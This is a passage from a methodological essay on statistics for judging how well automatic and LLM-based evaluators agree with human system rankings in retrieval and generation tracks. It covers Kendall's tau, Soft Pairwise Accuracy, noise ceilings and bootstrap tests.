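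The simulations probably conflict in part because they define equal systems differently. If the win by .90 in the 12-topic example were by .66 instead, the two systems would have identical averages, but the ranks would not change and Wilcoxon would still give p = .034. That is a false alarm if equal systems are defined as having equal averages. If a simulation instead draws both systems' scores from the same distribution, the differences are symmetric, as the test assumes, and such lopsided data are rare.

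The t-test therefore looks safer for comparing an evaluator with a leaderboard of averages. Rankel and colleagues chose Wilcoxon because paired tests have more power than unpaired ones when topics differ a lot in difficulty, but that reason supports a paired t-test equally well. Either version of the accuracy works with any paired test. Wilcoxon is still better when per-topic scores contain occasional gross errors, because a single grading failure can dominate an average and a t-test but gives the Wilcoxon test only one badly placed rank.

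### Differences that only the evaluator finds

The fourth row of the table of outcomes, where only the evaluator's test is significant, is empty for X, Y and Z, but in published comparisons it often contains many pairs. ROUGE-1's precision of .24 means that most of its significant pairs belong in that row. In their study of GPT-4's relevance judgments, Otero and colleagues found a very high rate of pairs of search systems that differed significantly under GPT-4's judgments but not under human judgments, which they call false positives.

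That label assumes the human test is right. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The Statistical Advantage of Automatic NLG Metrics at the System Level*, point out that human ratings are right on average but vary a lot, while automatic metrics are consistent but biased. In machine translation, metrics often found a significant difference where human ratings did not. Wei and Jia also found that metrics were better than people at predicting which of two systems is truly better when there were few human judgments or when the systems were close in quality.

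Some invented figures show how both explanations lead to the same row. Suppose one system is truly better by .05, and the difference in human scores varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of .20. Over 22 topics the average difference has a standard error of .20/√22, or .043, so a lead of .05 is usually not significant. If an evaluator's differences have a standard deviation of only .03, their average has a standard error of .006, and the evaluator will easily detect the real difference that the human test missed.

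Now suppose that the two systems are equally good, but the evaluator gives higher scores to longer answers and so scores one system .02 higher on a typical topic. That difference is three standard errors, so it is also significant, even though the systems are equally good. With the verdict version, both cases count against the evaluator.

Even where no single human test is significant, the human averages can help show whether the evaluator's extra differences are real or due to bias. They should favor the same system as the evaluator in clearly more than half of those pairs if the differences are mostly real, and in about half if bias explains them. Having people judge more topics for a sample of these pairs would be better evidence, though it costs more.

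Otero and colleagues' result is also harder to interpret because GPT-4 and the assessors judged different topics. If GPT-4 judged more topics as well, the tests on its judgments would have detected smaller differences, which would look like false positives.

### Soft Pairwise Accuracy

Thompson and colleagues keep the significance test but remove the cut. For each pair of systems, they compute a one-sided p-value for the claim that the first system is better. It is close to 0 when the first is clearly better, close to 1 when the second is clearly better, and around .5 when the data favour neither. They do this once with human scores and once with the metric's scores, and define

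Soft Pairwise Accuracy = 1 − the average absolute gap between the two p-values, over all pairs.

Soft Pairwise Accuracy is pairwise accuracy with partial credit. If every p-value were rounded to 0 or 1, the gap would be 0 for a concordant pair and 1 for a discordant one, and the statistic would be plain pairwise accuracy. The p-values come from a permutation test on the average scores instead of the Wilcoxon test, which avoids the conflict between test and leaderboard.

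In the running example, suppose the official one-sided p-value is .40 for A–B and C–D and .01 for the other 13 pairs. X reverses both close pairs, so its p-value for each is .60, a gap of .20. It matches the official values on the other pairs, so its gaps total .40. Y has a gap of .20 on C–D and a gap of .98 on E–F, where its p-value is .99 instead of .01. It matches on the other pairs, for a total of 1.18. Z has .10 instead of .01 on the eight pairs it fails to separate and matches on the other seven, for a total of .72.

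| Evaluator | Sum of gaps | Soft Pairwise Accuracy | Verdict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | .40 | .973 | 1 |
| Y | 1.18 | .921 | .933 |
| Z | .72 | .952 | .467 |

Z now ranks between X and Y because it put the right system ahead in every pair and erred only in showing less significant differences than the official scores. Y loses most on the one pair where it showed a significant difference in the wrong direction.

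An evaluator still gets some credit without detecting any differences. If it gave every pair a p-value of .50, it would be off by .49 on 13 pairs and by .10 on two, for a score of .56. If the systems did not differ, the official p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the same evaluator would score about .75. That is less than the .99 possible with the verdict version on Rankel and colleagues' 2011 data, but a score of .75 on very similar systems is still not evidence of a good evaluator.

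*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) looks for a statistic that people can interpret, that can tell evaluators apart, and that ranks them stably. Thompson and colleagues report gains on the last two. Their statistic changed less than pairwise accuracy when they used fewer systems or fewer translated segments, and it found more significant differences between metrics. It also separated several metrics that had tied under pairwise accuracy. WMT adopted it in 2024 as its official system-level measure.

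Soft Pairwise Accuracy is harder to interpret than direction accuracy. A direction accuracy of 12/13 means the evaluator got one established difference wrong, and anyone can look up which one. A Soft Pairwise Accuracy of .921 could come from one confident reversal, as with Y, or from small gaps of .08 on every pair.

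## How the number of systems and the choice of topics change the result

Two researchers can test the same evaluator and report very different agreement if they choose different systems or topics. Including a few very weak systems can raise any of the statistics above, and using a small sample of topics can lower most of them.

### Short lists of systems

Reversing one pair among n systems changes tau by 4/(n(n − 1)), which is .133 for six systems and .011 for 20. With six systems, rho has 36 possible values and tau has 16. This makes rho look more precise, but X and Y still get the same rho.

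Each system also has more influence in a short list. A system takes part in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n, so one misjudged system can put a third of the pairs in the wrong order when there are six systems, but only about a thirtieth when there are 59. The table shows the results when an evaluator ranks the worst system first and all the others in the correct order.

| Systems | Change in tau from one pair | Tau | Rho | Tau-AP |
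|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | .133 | .333 | .143 | .087 |
| 20 | .011 | .800 | .714 | .627 |
| 59 | .001 | .932 | .900 | .840 |

Chance also affects tau more when there are fewer systems. If an evaluator orders systems at random, its tau averages 0, with a standard deviation of .355 for six systems, .162 for 20 and .089 for 59.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-sorted the 2024 RAG track's runs by UMBRELA's own grades. Tau between UMBRELA and the assessors was then .49 among the top 15 runs, .38 among the top ten and −.40 among the top five. Five runs form only ten pairs, so a tau of −.40 means that seven pairs were reversed. If two of those seven had come out the other way, tau would have been 0.

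### Weak systems raise agreement

Suppose we add four systems that barely work, with official averages of .05, .04, .03 and .02, to the six in the running example. Every evaluator ranks them last and in the official order, so the new systems add no ranking errors. The significance tests find differences between the new systems and A to F, but not among the new systems.

| Statistic | X, six systems | X, ten systems | Y, six systems | Y, ten systems |
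|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | .886 | .976 | .886 | .976 |
| Tau | .733 | .911 | .733 | .911 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r + 1/s | .660 | .842 | .845 | .928 |
| Tau-AP | .467 | .704 | .787 | .881 |
| Direction version | 1 | 1 | .923 | .973 |
| Verdict version | 1 | 1 | .933 | .978 |

Pairwise accuracy rises from .867 to .956 for both evaluators. Z gains more under the verdict version, from .467 to .822, because its noisy scores are still accurate enough to distinguish a working system from a broken one.

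If systems are added and the ranking mistakes stay the same, rho, tau and tau-AP all move closer to 1. Rho's distance from 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of systems, tau's to the square, and tau-AP's to the number itself. Tau-AP rises most slowly because it gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

The RAGTIME results show a large effect of this kind. One team, from Democritus University of Thrace, submitted ten runs that scored between 0 and .019 on the track's combined measure under human assessment, while the best run scored .145. Over the 57 runs with both a human and an automatic score, the figures that Lawrie and colleagues published give a tau of about .63 between the two rankings, close to the .622 they reported. Tau falls to about .47 without the ten Thrace runs, and to about .37 if four more runs that scored below .04 are also removed.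 The Thrace runs raised tau because they were easy to rank below the others. Of the 470 pairs between a Thrace run and another team's run, the automatic tool put 464 in the same order as the human assessment.

Clarke and Dietz found a milder effect in the 2024 RAG track, where removing the 15 weakest of 75 runs lowered tau from .89 to .84. The two rankings disagreed on roughly 150 pairs of runs, but only about ten of these were among the 1,005 pairs that included at least one of the removed runs.

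This matters less when researchers compare several evaluators on the same runs. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, built large sets of search systems for seven TREC collections and correlated the rankings that eight effectiveness measures produced. Removing weak systems changed the correlations but hardly changed which measures appeared similar. All eight measures used human judgments, so the result may not hold for language models used as evaluators if their errors are concentrated among strong systems. Still, it suggests that including many weak systems is most misleading when someone compares a tau from one track with a tau from another.

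### Agreement on close pairs

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) dropped easy pairs of systems rather than weak systems, computing tau only over pairs whose automatic scores were close. For the metric BERTScore, tau was .77 over all pairs of 16 summarisation systems and .42 over the closest 20% (24 pairs). Papers on summarisation typically reported gains of about half a point on ROUGE-1. Among pairs that differed by less than that, tau between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was .08 on one dataset and 0 on another.

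*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to chatbot evaluators. The official ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Most of the evaluators use a language model to grade answers or compare them with a fixed reference model's answers. For each evaluator, the table gives tau over all pairs of models and over pairs whose automatic scores differ by less than a typical published improvement.

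| Evaluator | Margin in points | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 2 | .869 | .196 |
| MixEval | 2 | .808 | .384 |
| MT-bench | 0.5 | .788 | .349 |
| Arena-Hard | 2 | .773 | .207 |

Some of the paper's values at smaller margins, such as −1.000 and −.600 for a harder version of MixEval, were probably computed from only a few pairs. But the drop at the typical margins is large for every evaluator, and Xu and colleagues conclude that gains of this size on these evaluators are not meaningful.

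A low tau on close pairs may mean that the evaluator cannot detect small differences, or that the human ranking has the close systems in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and say that there may be too few human judgments to decide between the two explanations. The direction version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy helps by removing pairs that the human scores cannot separate, but among close systems it may leave almost no pairs to count.

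Xu and colleagues also found that an evaluator with a single reference model works well only for systems of a certain strength. If the reference is far better than two systems, both get a win rate of zero, and the evaluator can't tell which is better. An overall tau can be high even when the evaluator is useless in one part of the range of system strength.

### Near-duplicate runs

The pilot data that Farzi and colleagues released include 59 RAGTIME runs from 13 teams. The 59 runs form 1,711 pairs, while the 13 runs that the teams marked as their first priority form 78. The full set has about 22 times as many pairs but provides less than 22 times as much evidence, because runs from one team often share a search component, a language model and most of their code. When Lawrie and colleagues compared which documents the runs cited, each team's runs formed a clear cluster, and the Thrace runs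 were the most alike. Three of the 13 teams belong to one research centre at Johns Hopkins University, and together they submitted 29 of the track's 61 report runs.

Near-duplicate systems make some mistakes count several times. Suppose the team behind F enters three almost identical versions of it, or the team behind A does, and every evaluator orders the versions correctly among themselves.

| Systems | Tau for X | Tau for Y |
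|---|---|---|
| Original six | .733 | .733 |
| Three versions of F | .857 | .714 |
| Three versions of A | .714 | .857 |

X looks better if F's team submitted extra runs, and Y looks better if A's team did. Rho rises from .886 to .952 for the evaluator that benefits and falls to .833 for the other. Tau-AP favours Y in both cases, though X scores much lower with duplicates near the top (.419) than near the bottom (.619). The direction version usually drops the pairs within a team, since the official tests seldom separate near-copies. With three versions of F, however, it still counts Y's misjudgment of F three times, so Y gets 20/23 (.870) instead of .923.

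An evaluator orders near-identical systems from the same team almost at random, which adds noise and pulls tau and rho towards 0. Wilcoxon paired accuracy instead counts a finding of no difference between such systems as correct.

Keeping one run per team avoids both problems but makes tau coarse again, with steps of .026 for 13 runs. A compromise is to draw one run per team at random, compute the statistic, repeat this many times and average the results. This uses every run while giving each team equal weight.

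### Fewer topics, less agreement

Ferro found that the number of topics affected tau and tau-AP more than the number of systems did. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the number of topics for UMBRELA on 77 search runs. Assessors had judged 27 topics without help from the model. The researchers drew random subsets of those topics 100 times and averaged the resulting taus.

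| Topics | Run-level tau, nDCG@20 | Run-level tau, nDCG@100 | Per-topic tau, nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | .890 | .944 | .553 |
| 18 | .811 | .904 | .544 |
| 9 | .768 | .875 | .566 |

With fewer topics, run-level tau falls because the evaluator's errors cancel out less, and because the human averages of similar runs move closer together or swap places by chance. Per-topic tau stays about the same because it is an average of one value per topic, so having fewer topics makes it less certain but does not lower it.

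The researchers take these figures as evidence that about ten topics can give reasonable run-level agreement. That may be true for a rough ranking of 77 mixed runs, but when agreement drops from .890 to .768, the number of reversed pairs roughly doubles.

Some of this disagreement would occur even with a perfect evaluator. The table shows the expected agreement between the rankings of two groups of flawless assessors, each judging its own random set of topics. These values are based on two assumptions: the official averages of A to F are the systems' true quality, and the difference between any two systems varies across topics with a standard deviation of .20. A simple test on average differences replaces the Wilcoxon test.

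| Topics in each set | Tau | Pairwise accuracy | Direction version | Verdict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .89 | .94 | above .99 | .95 |
| 25 | .83 | .91 | .99 | .81 |
| 10 | .72 | .86 | .97 | .76 |

With ten topics, two flawless human rankings agree with each other about as well as X agrees with the official ranking. Rho would be somewhat higher than tau because most swaps are between neighbouring systems. Tau-AP would be lower because A and B are the hardest pair to order and carry the most weight.

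The direction version barely changes, but the number of pairs it counts falls from about 13 to 8. The verdict version drops sharply at 25 topics because many real differences are then just large enough for a test to detect about half the time, so the test often detects them in one group but not the other. With very few topics, it rises again because the test detects nothing in either group.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

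Researchers can estimate the noise ceiling by splitting the topics, which measures how much the system ranking depends on the choice of topics, or by asking a second group of assessors to judge the same topics, which measures how much it depends on the assessors.

The split-half method divides the topics at random into two halves, ranks the systems by the official scores on each half, computes the statistic between the two rankings, and averages it over many random splits. Because each ranking uses only half the topics, the average underestimates the ceiling for the full set. With 22 assessed topics, it gives the ceiling for 11. Computing the agreement for several smaller numbers of topics and extending the curve to the full set gives a rough correction.

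Deutsch and colleagues instead used resampling. They drew two full-sized random sets of documents, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on each set, and repeated this 1,000 times. With 100 judged documents, the tau between the two human rankings was only about .8 to .85. The automatic metrics' rankings were also unstable on 100 documents, but nearly constant when the metrics were computed on all 11,490 test documents. Most of the remaining noise therefore came from the human judgments, and the gains from judging more documents were already shrinking. They suggested that making human judgments more consistent would help more than collecting more of them.

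*Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) proposes estimators of the expected tau and tau-AP between the ranking that a set of topics produces and the ranking by true quality.

The agreement between official rankings from two halves of the topics is a suitable ceiling for an evaluator that sees different topics from the assessors, or for judging how well a result will hold on new topics. It is too low for an evaluator that grades the same answers as the assessors. If the sample of topics happens to favour system A over system B, it favours A in both the official and the automatic scores, so a good evaluator can agree with the official ranking better than the two halves agree with each other.

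For an evaluator that uses the same topics, agreement between assessors gives a better ceiling. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that when Voorhees compared rankings from different assessors, tau ranged from .841 to .996 and averaged .938. The overview repeated the exercise with 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets and found an average tau of .927 for average precision over the first 100 results, but only .739 for a measure that depends on the position of the first relevant document. None of the swaps between systems was significant under a Wilcoxon test, so the direction version's ceiling was 1 on these data, while tau's was well below 1.

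Another ceiling comes from the 1999 TREC question-answering track, where Qaviar's benchmark was the average tau of .956 between one-assessor rankings and the official three-assessor ranking. NIST slides also give an average of .963 between pairs of one-assessor rankings. Both values are probably a little high as ceilings, because the rankings share judgments. Two one-assessor rankings drawn at random from three assessors would use the same person on about a third of the questions, and the official ranking includes the judgments of the assessor it is compared with. The track also had 198 questions, many more than most recent tracks have assessed.

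The order in which assessors see documents can also change the ceiling on agreement. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) compared eight sets of judgments of the same runs. Assessors saw the documents in random order for four sets and the most promising documents first for the other four. The lowest tau between any two sets was .733. Agreement was highest between two sets in the prioritised order and lowest between sets in different orders. Two assessors who see the documents in the same order may share a bias, so high agreement between them does not guarantee that either is right.

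Recent tracks often lack the data for this kind of ceiling. Upadhyay and colleagues had no budget for a second assessor in 2024 and say that their study lacks an important point of reference as a result. The overview of RAGTIME 2025 does not report a second full assessment. Its closest substitute is a check of the model that filled in missing citation judgments. On 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about .81, similar to the agreement the coordinators found when they checked a small sample by hand.

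Lawrie and colleagues also compared the automatic tool's ranking on short reports with its ranking on long ones. Tau was .600 for the combined measure, about the same as the .622 between the tool and the assessors on short reports. They suggest that noise in the tool may explain the difference between the two rankings, but systems may also differ in how well they write long reports.

An alternative is to compare an evaluator's agreement with the agreement between existing collections. *GenTREC* (2025) did this for a test collection generated by language models, where this is a fairer standard than a tau of 1. The study ranked the same systems on several TREC collections that differed only in their topics, and the correlations varied with the topic set and the measure. GenTREC's agreement with the other collections was better than TREC-5's on three of four measures and comparable to that of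 TREC-6, TREC-7 and TREC-8.

Comparing a subset of the topics with the full set that contains it inflates agreement, because the two share topics. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared its samples of 25 queries with the full set of 82. This is a reasonable way to check that a sample is not unusual, but it does not give a noise ceiling.

### The rule that .9 means "equivalent"

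The common rule that a tau of at least .9 makes two rankings equivalent comes from Voorhees, who reasoned that if changing only the assessor lowers tau to about .94, comparisons cannot be much more precise than that. Ferro notes that she also took values below .8 as a sign of noticeable changes, and that later authors adopted both as standard thresholds. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) still used the .9 criterion to call rankings from human and automatic judgments equivalent, with taus of .90 to .93 on two collections.

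Voorhees's reasoning is sound for her data, but the .9 threshold does not transfer well to lists with a different number of systems. With six systems, only a perfect ranking has a tau above .9. With 59 systems, the threshold allows up to 85 reversed pairs, and an evaluator that ranks the worst system first and the other 58 correctly still passes with .932. X failed with six systems but passed, at .911, after four broken systems were added.

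Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, showed that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. Ferro quotes their explanation that tau tends to be higher when the runs' scores cover a wide range.

Carterette (2009) objected in *On rank correlation and the distance between rankings* that the usual statistics treat the systems as the sample, while researchers want to know whether the agreement would hold on other topics. Systems also resemble one another, so their scores rise and fall together, which almost guarantees a positive tau even between barely related measurements. Ferro cites an earlier study in which assigning relevance to retrieved documents at random still produced correlations of about .4 to .5 with the real ranking, so a tau of .5 on such data may be no better than chance. Carterette proposed estimating how likely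 an alternative ranking is, given the official scores on a sample of topics, so that a swap between two systems that the topics barely separate counts for little.

A fixed threshold is no better for the other statistics. A rho of .9 usually corresponds to a lower tau, and Ferro notes that no accepted threshold exists for tau-AP. Paired accuracy depends on how many system pairs the official tests separate. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) proposes rank correlations that account for the statistical significance of score differences.

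Voorhees's argument is useful mainly for its comparison with human disagreement. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) follows that comparison more closely than most papers that cite .9. Adding documents found by new search systems to an old collection left tau at .993 or higher, and the paper judged the change negligible because a different assessor would have caused a larger one. Qaviar's .920 is also above .9 but below the .956 for single assessors. In a track with 16 assessed topics and many similar systems, a second human ranking might not reach .9 either, and an evaluator at .85 could be as good as the data can measure.

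## Significance tests and confidence intervals for agreement

The difference between an evaluator at .85 and one at .90 may be partly due to chance, and papers often address this by calling a result "significant". They use that word for four different claims: that an evaluator agrees with the official ranking better than chance, that the reported value is precise, that one evaluator agrees with the official ranking better than another does, and that two systems really differ. Each claim needs its own test, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

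### Better than chance

The standard test compares tau with the values it would take if the evaluator put the systems in random order. If all orders are equally likely and there are no ties, tau averages 0 and has variance

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

If the two rankings are unrelated, Kendall's tau for n = 59 systems has variance 246/30,798 = .0080, a standard deviation of about .09. Spearman's rho has variance 1/(n − 1), so its standard deviation is .13.

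Farzi and colleagues included a baseline evaluator that uses no language model and instead adds up a BM25 score, keyword matches, answer length and the share of query terms covered. On the combined measure for the 59 RAGTIME runs, the baseline's tau with the official scores was .251. This is significant, at 2.8 standard deviations above zero (p of about .005), but the baseline still put about 640 of the 1,711 pairs of runs, or 37%, in the wrong order.

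Its rho of .374 is also 2.8 standard deviations above zero, but its tau-AP is only .055. In a random order, the count C(i) in tau-AP is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to i − 1, which gives a variance of

(n − 1 + 2H) / (3(n − 1)²), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

For 59 systems the standard deviation is .08, so the baseline's tau-AP is well within the range of chance. The baseline beats chance on the other two statistics but not on this one, because it orders the systems near the top of its own list little better than at random.

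With few systems, counting the possible orders gives a more accurate p-value than the normal approximation. Six systems have 720 possible orders. Only 20 of them have two or fewer discordant pairs, so X's tau of .733 has an exact two-sided p-value of 40/720 = .056. The normal approximation gives .039. For rho, 12 orders have a sum of d² of 4 or less, so X's rho of .886 has an exact two-sided p-value of 24/720 = .033. At the .05 level, the same ranking is significant by the exact test for rho but not by the exact test for tau. Researchers should choose the statistic before seeing the p-values.

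A small p-value rules out only the explanation that the evaluator's order is unrelated to the official one. It does not show that the evaluator is good, because a random order is a very low standard. As Carterette pointed out, the scores of related systems rise and fall together, so even a poor evaluator tends to beat a random order. Runs from the same team add to the problem. If each RAGTIME team's runs behaved like a single system, n would be 13 instead of 59, the standard deviation would be .21, and a tau of .251 would no longer be significant.

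A permutation test can set a harder standard. The tester keeps the official scores in place, shuffles the automatic scores among the items, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as high as the observed one) divided by (1 + the number of shuffles). Adding 1 counts the observed arrangement, so p can never be zero. *UtilityBench* (2026) used such a test for rho between human and model scores of single records, but shuffled only within groups of records with the same source and answerability. Every shuffle therefore preserved any correlation that came only from differences between the groups. None of the 9,999 shuffles reached the observed rho, so p was .0001.

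The same restriction would work for a leaderboard. Shuffling only among the stronger systems tests whether the evaluator orders them better than chance, without counting easy pairs of a strong and a weak system.

A nonsignificant result means little when there are few systems. With four, even perfect agreement between the rankings gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = .083.

### How precise the value is

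A confidence interval is usually more informative than a test against zero. When a paper gives only tau and the number of systems, a reader can get a rough interval from the Fisher transformation by taking the inverse hyperbolic tangent of tau, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(.437/(n − 4)), and converting both ends back with the hyperbolic tangent. For the baseline's .251 with 59 systems, this gives .08 to .41, which means between 30% and 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. For X's .733 with six systems, it gives .02 to .95, which provides almost no information. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and independent systems, and it is undefined for a tau of 1.

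Researchers who have the two score tables can use the bootstrap instead. For a bootstrap over topics, the steps are:

1. Draw as many topics as the tables have, at random and with replacement, so that some topics appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take the same drawn topics from the official and the automatic table, and recompute every system's two averages.
3. Recompute tau.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, sort the results, and cut off 2.5% at each end.

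The researcher can draw systems in the same way, or draw both. The choice decides what the interval is about.

| Drawn at random | Held fixed | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Systems | The same systems on other topics of this kind |
| Systems | Topics | Other systems of this kind on the same topics |
| Both | Nothing | Other systems on other topics |

The first row applies to a track organiser who wants to know whether this year's leaderboard is trustworthy, and the last row applies to a developer who wants to use the evaluator next year on systems that do not exist yet.

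In the running example, X and Y have the same tau of .733, but the topic bootstrap gives X an interval that reaches higher. Suppose that there are 25 topics, that the difference between any two systems varies across topics with a standard deviation of .20, and that the averages of X and Y barely change from one draw to the next, while the official averages do change. A leads B by only .01, so B comes out ahead in about 40% of the draws, and D comes out ahead of C equally often. X ranks B above A and D above C, so its tau is 1 when both pairs flip and no other pair does, which happens in roughly one draw in seven. Y ranks F above E, but E's lead of .13 almost never disappears, so Y's tau can hardly exceed .867.

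Drawing systems with replacement causes two problems. First, a system drawn twice ties with itself in both rankings. On average this ties one pair in n, so with six systems a perfect evaluator would average only .83 on tau-a, and tau-b is the better choice. Second, a perfect ranking stays perfect whichever systems are drawn, so the interval for Z would run from 1 to 1, even though a seventh system might well have been out of place.

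Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested which of the three bootstraps works best. They split the systems and documents of three summarisation datasets into halves, computed a 95% interval for a metric's correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. For system-level correlations, it did 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only documents, 76% to 81% when they resampled only systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. They recommended resampling both because that came closest to 95%.

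The ranking of the methods seems right, but 95% is the wrong target for this check, because a 95% interval is meant to contain the true correlation and the check used a second estimate with its own sampling error. If both halves have errors of the same size, a correct 95% interval contains the second estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the intervals from resampling systems alone were nearly right, and those from resampling both systems and documents were too wide on two of the three datasets. The intervals from resampling documents alone were still much too narrow for predicting how a metric would do on new systems, but that method doesn't measure variation across systems.

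The confidence intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, the interval for tau ran from .49 to .74 on a dataset with 58 systems, and from −.09 to .84 on one with 16. On the smaller dataset, ROUGE-2 might therefore order anywhere from fewer than half to about nine in ten pairs of systems correctly.

Those figures come from metrics that language models have since overtaken, but recent studies of language-model judges find similar uncertainty. *NormasTCU* (2026), a collection for searching the rules of Brazil's federal audit court, compares rankings of 15 search systems over 46 queries, using four measures and labels from three language models under two prompts each. Eight of the 24 resulting taus reached the customary .9, but only five had a 90% interval entirely above it in a bootstrap over queries. The human results were even less stable. Against a reference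 that averaged four experts, two of the experts had taus of .16 and .30 on recall over the first ten results, with intervals that reached below zero, although the reference included their own judgments. Those two had also judged fewer documents than the others, which probably explains some of this.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ranked nine systems using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote. Five language models judged the same answers, and the tau between each model's ranking and the human ranking ranged from .17 to .89. The median tau was .667, with an interval of .556 to .722. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median would exceed .8, but the data did not support it.

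That interval extends two pairs below the estimate and only one pair above it. Lopsided intervals are common when agreement is high, because each bootstrap draw adds noise to already noisy averages, and noise mostly reduces agreement. *NormasTCU* used the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which shifts the cut-off points to compensate.

Han and Kim also simulated judges that made as many mistakes as the real ones, but at random. Every real judge's observed tau fell within the simulated range, so with nine systems, tau could not distinguish a consistently biased judge from one that made random errors. More votes could have narrowed the interval but would not have added systems. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) avoids a similar problem on a benchmark with four systems by reporting only the estimate, without an interval.

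These three recent studies resample topics, votes or source texts and keep the systems fixed, so their intervals apply to the same systems on new questions. They probably understate the uncertainty for a reader who wants to apply the judge to new systems.

### Whether one evaluator is better than another

The errors in two evaluators' taus are correlated because both taus use the same official scores. If system A is better than system B but the assessed topics happen to favour B, every evaluator that ranks A first is marked wrong on that pair. Wei and Jia estimated that in machine translation and summarisation, even a perfect predictor of system quality would get about 5% of pairs wrong against noisy human rankings. Such errors lower both taus and mostly cancel in the difference between them. Suppose the taus are .80 and .72, each with a standard deviation of .05 over draws of topics. The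 two 95% intervals overlap, and if the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of .07 and would not be significant. If the taus have a correlation of .8 across draws, the standard deviation of the difference is only .03, and a lead of .08 is significant.

The paired bootstrap uses this. In each round it draws one set of topics, computes both evaluators' taus against the official scores for that set, and records the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of topics. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, used this method to compare two ways of labelling documents for search evaluation. In one, a language model writes a short program for each topic that grades all documents; in the other, a small classifier learns from the same 16 human labels. On three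 TREC collections the classifier's tau was lower by .059 to .085, and the intervals excluded zero. With 59 runs, a difference of .059 means about 50 more pairs of runs ordered differently from the official ranking. The paper does not correct for multiple comparisons, which matters more for its borderline results than for this one.

A paired permutation test assumes that the two evaluators are interchangeable. It first puts their scores on a common scale, since swapping a 7 out of 10 with a 0.7 out of 1 would distort both score tables. It then repeatedly swaps the two evaluators' scores at random, recomputes the difference in tau, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. Scores can be swapped by whole topic, whole system or single cell.

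Deutsch and colleagues compared such tests by measuring how often each detected a difference between the metric ROUGE-1 and a copy that read only a random share of each summary's words. The test that swaps single cells detected the difference most often. For system-level correlations, the paired bootstrap over systems and documents and Williams' test, which WMT long used to compare metrics, almost never detected it. Williams' test loses power when correlations are moderate. On one WMT language pair, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics, but only three after Deutsch and colleagues shifted the average correlation from .9 to .6.

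The experiment measured how often each test finds a real difference, but not how often it reports a false one. Cell swapping may report too many false differences. Suppose one evaluator consistently overrates F and another consistently overrates E. Random swapping gives each shuffled table about half of both biases, so the two tables have nearly equal averages and nearly equal taus. Almost any observed difference then looks large by comparison. The test has shown that the two evaluators are not interchangeable on these systems, but the one that is ahead could easily fall behind on systems that trigger different biases. Swapping whole systems is a better test of whether the lead would hold on other systems, but it has less power when there are few systems.

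The choice of statistic also affects how many differences are significant. Thompson and colleagues swapped whole segments to compare 21 translation metrics on 14 systems. Of the 210 pairs of metrics, 108 differed significantly in pairwise accuracy and 163 in Soft Pairwise Accuracy.

A paired test cannot correct for an official ranking that favours one evaluator. If a Llama-based evaluator agrees best with RAGTIME scores that another Llama model produced, adding topics will only make its lead more statistically significant.

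#### The .005 rule

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the UMBRELA evaluator on several language models and compared the resulting taus. They wrote that "significance tests do not apply to these measures" and treated differences of up to .005 in tau and rho as not significant. The quoted statement is true in the narrow sense that each model has only one tau per collection, which is too few for a t-test on the taus. But each tau is computed from a sample of queries, and the bootstrap and permutation tests above need only the per-query scores.

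The size of the margin is a bigger problem.

| Collection | Queries | Systems | Effect of one pair on tau | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, DeepSeek V3 | Tau, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 43 | 36 | .0032 | .893 | .898 | .869 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 54 | 59 | .0012 | .943 | .940 | .911 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 25 | 35 | .0034 | .911 | .929 | .946 |

In two of the three collections, .005 amounts to a single pair of systems, so the rule treats a change of two pairs as a real difference. Two groups of human assessors who made no errors, with 25 topics each, would disagree by far more than that. The rule also gives contradictory results. GPT-4o beats Llama 3.3 70B by .024 in 2019 and .032 in 2020, then loses by .035 in 2023, and all three gaps are several times the .005 margin. The models may really rank differently in different collections, but chance explains the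 results at least as well, and a paired bootstrap would help to decide.

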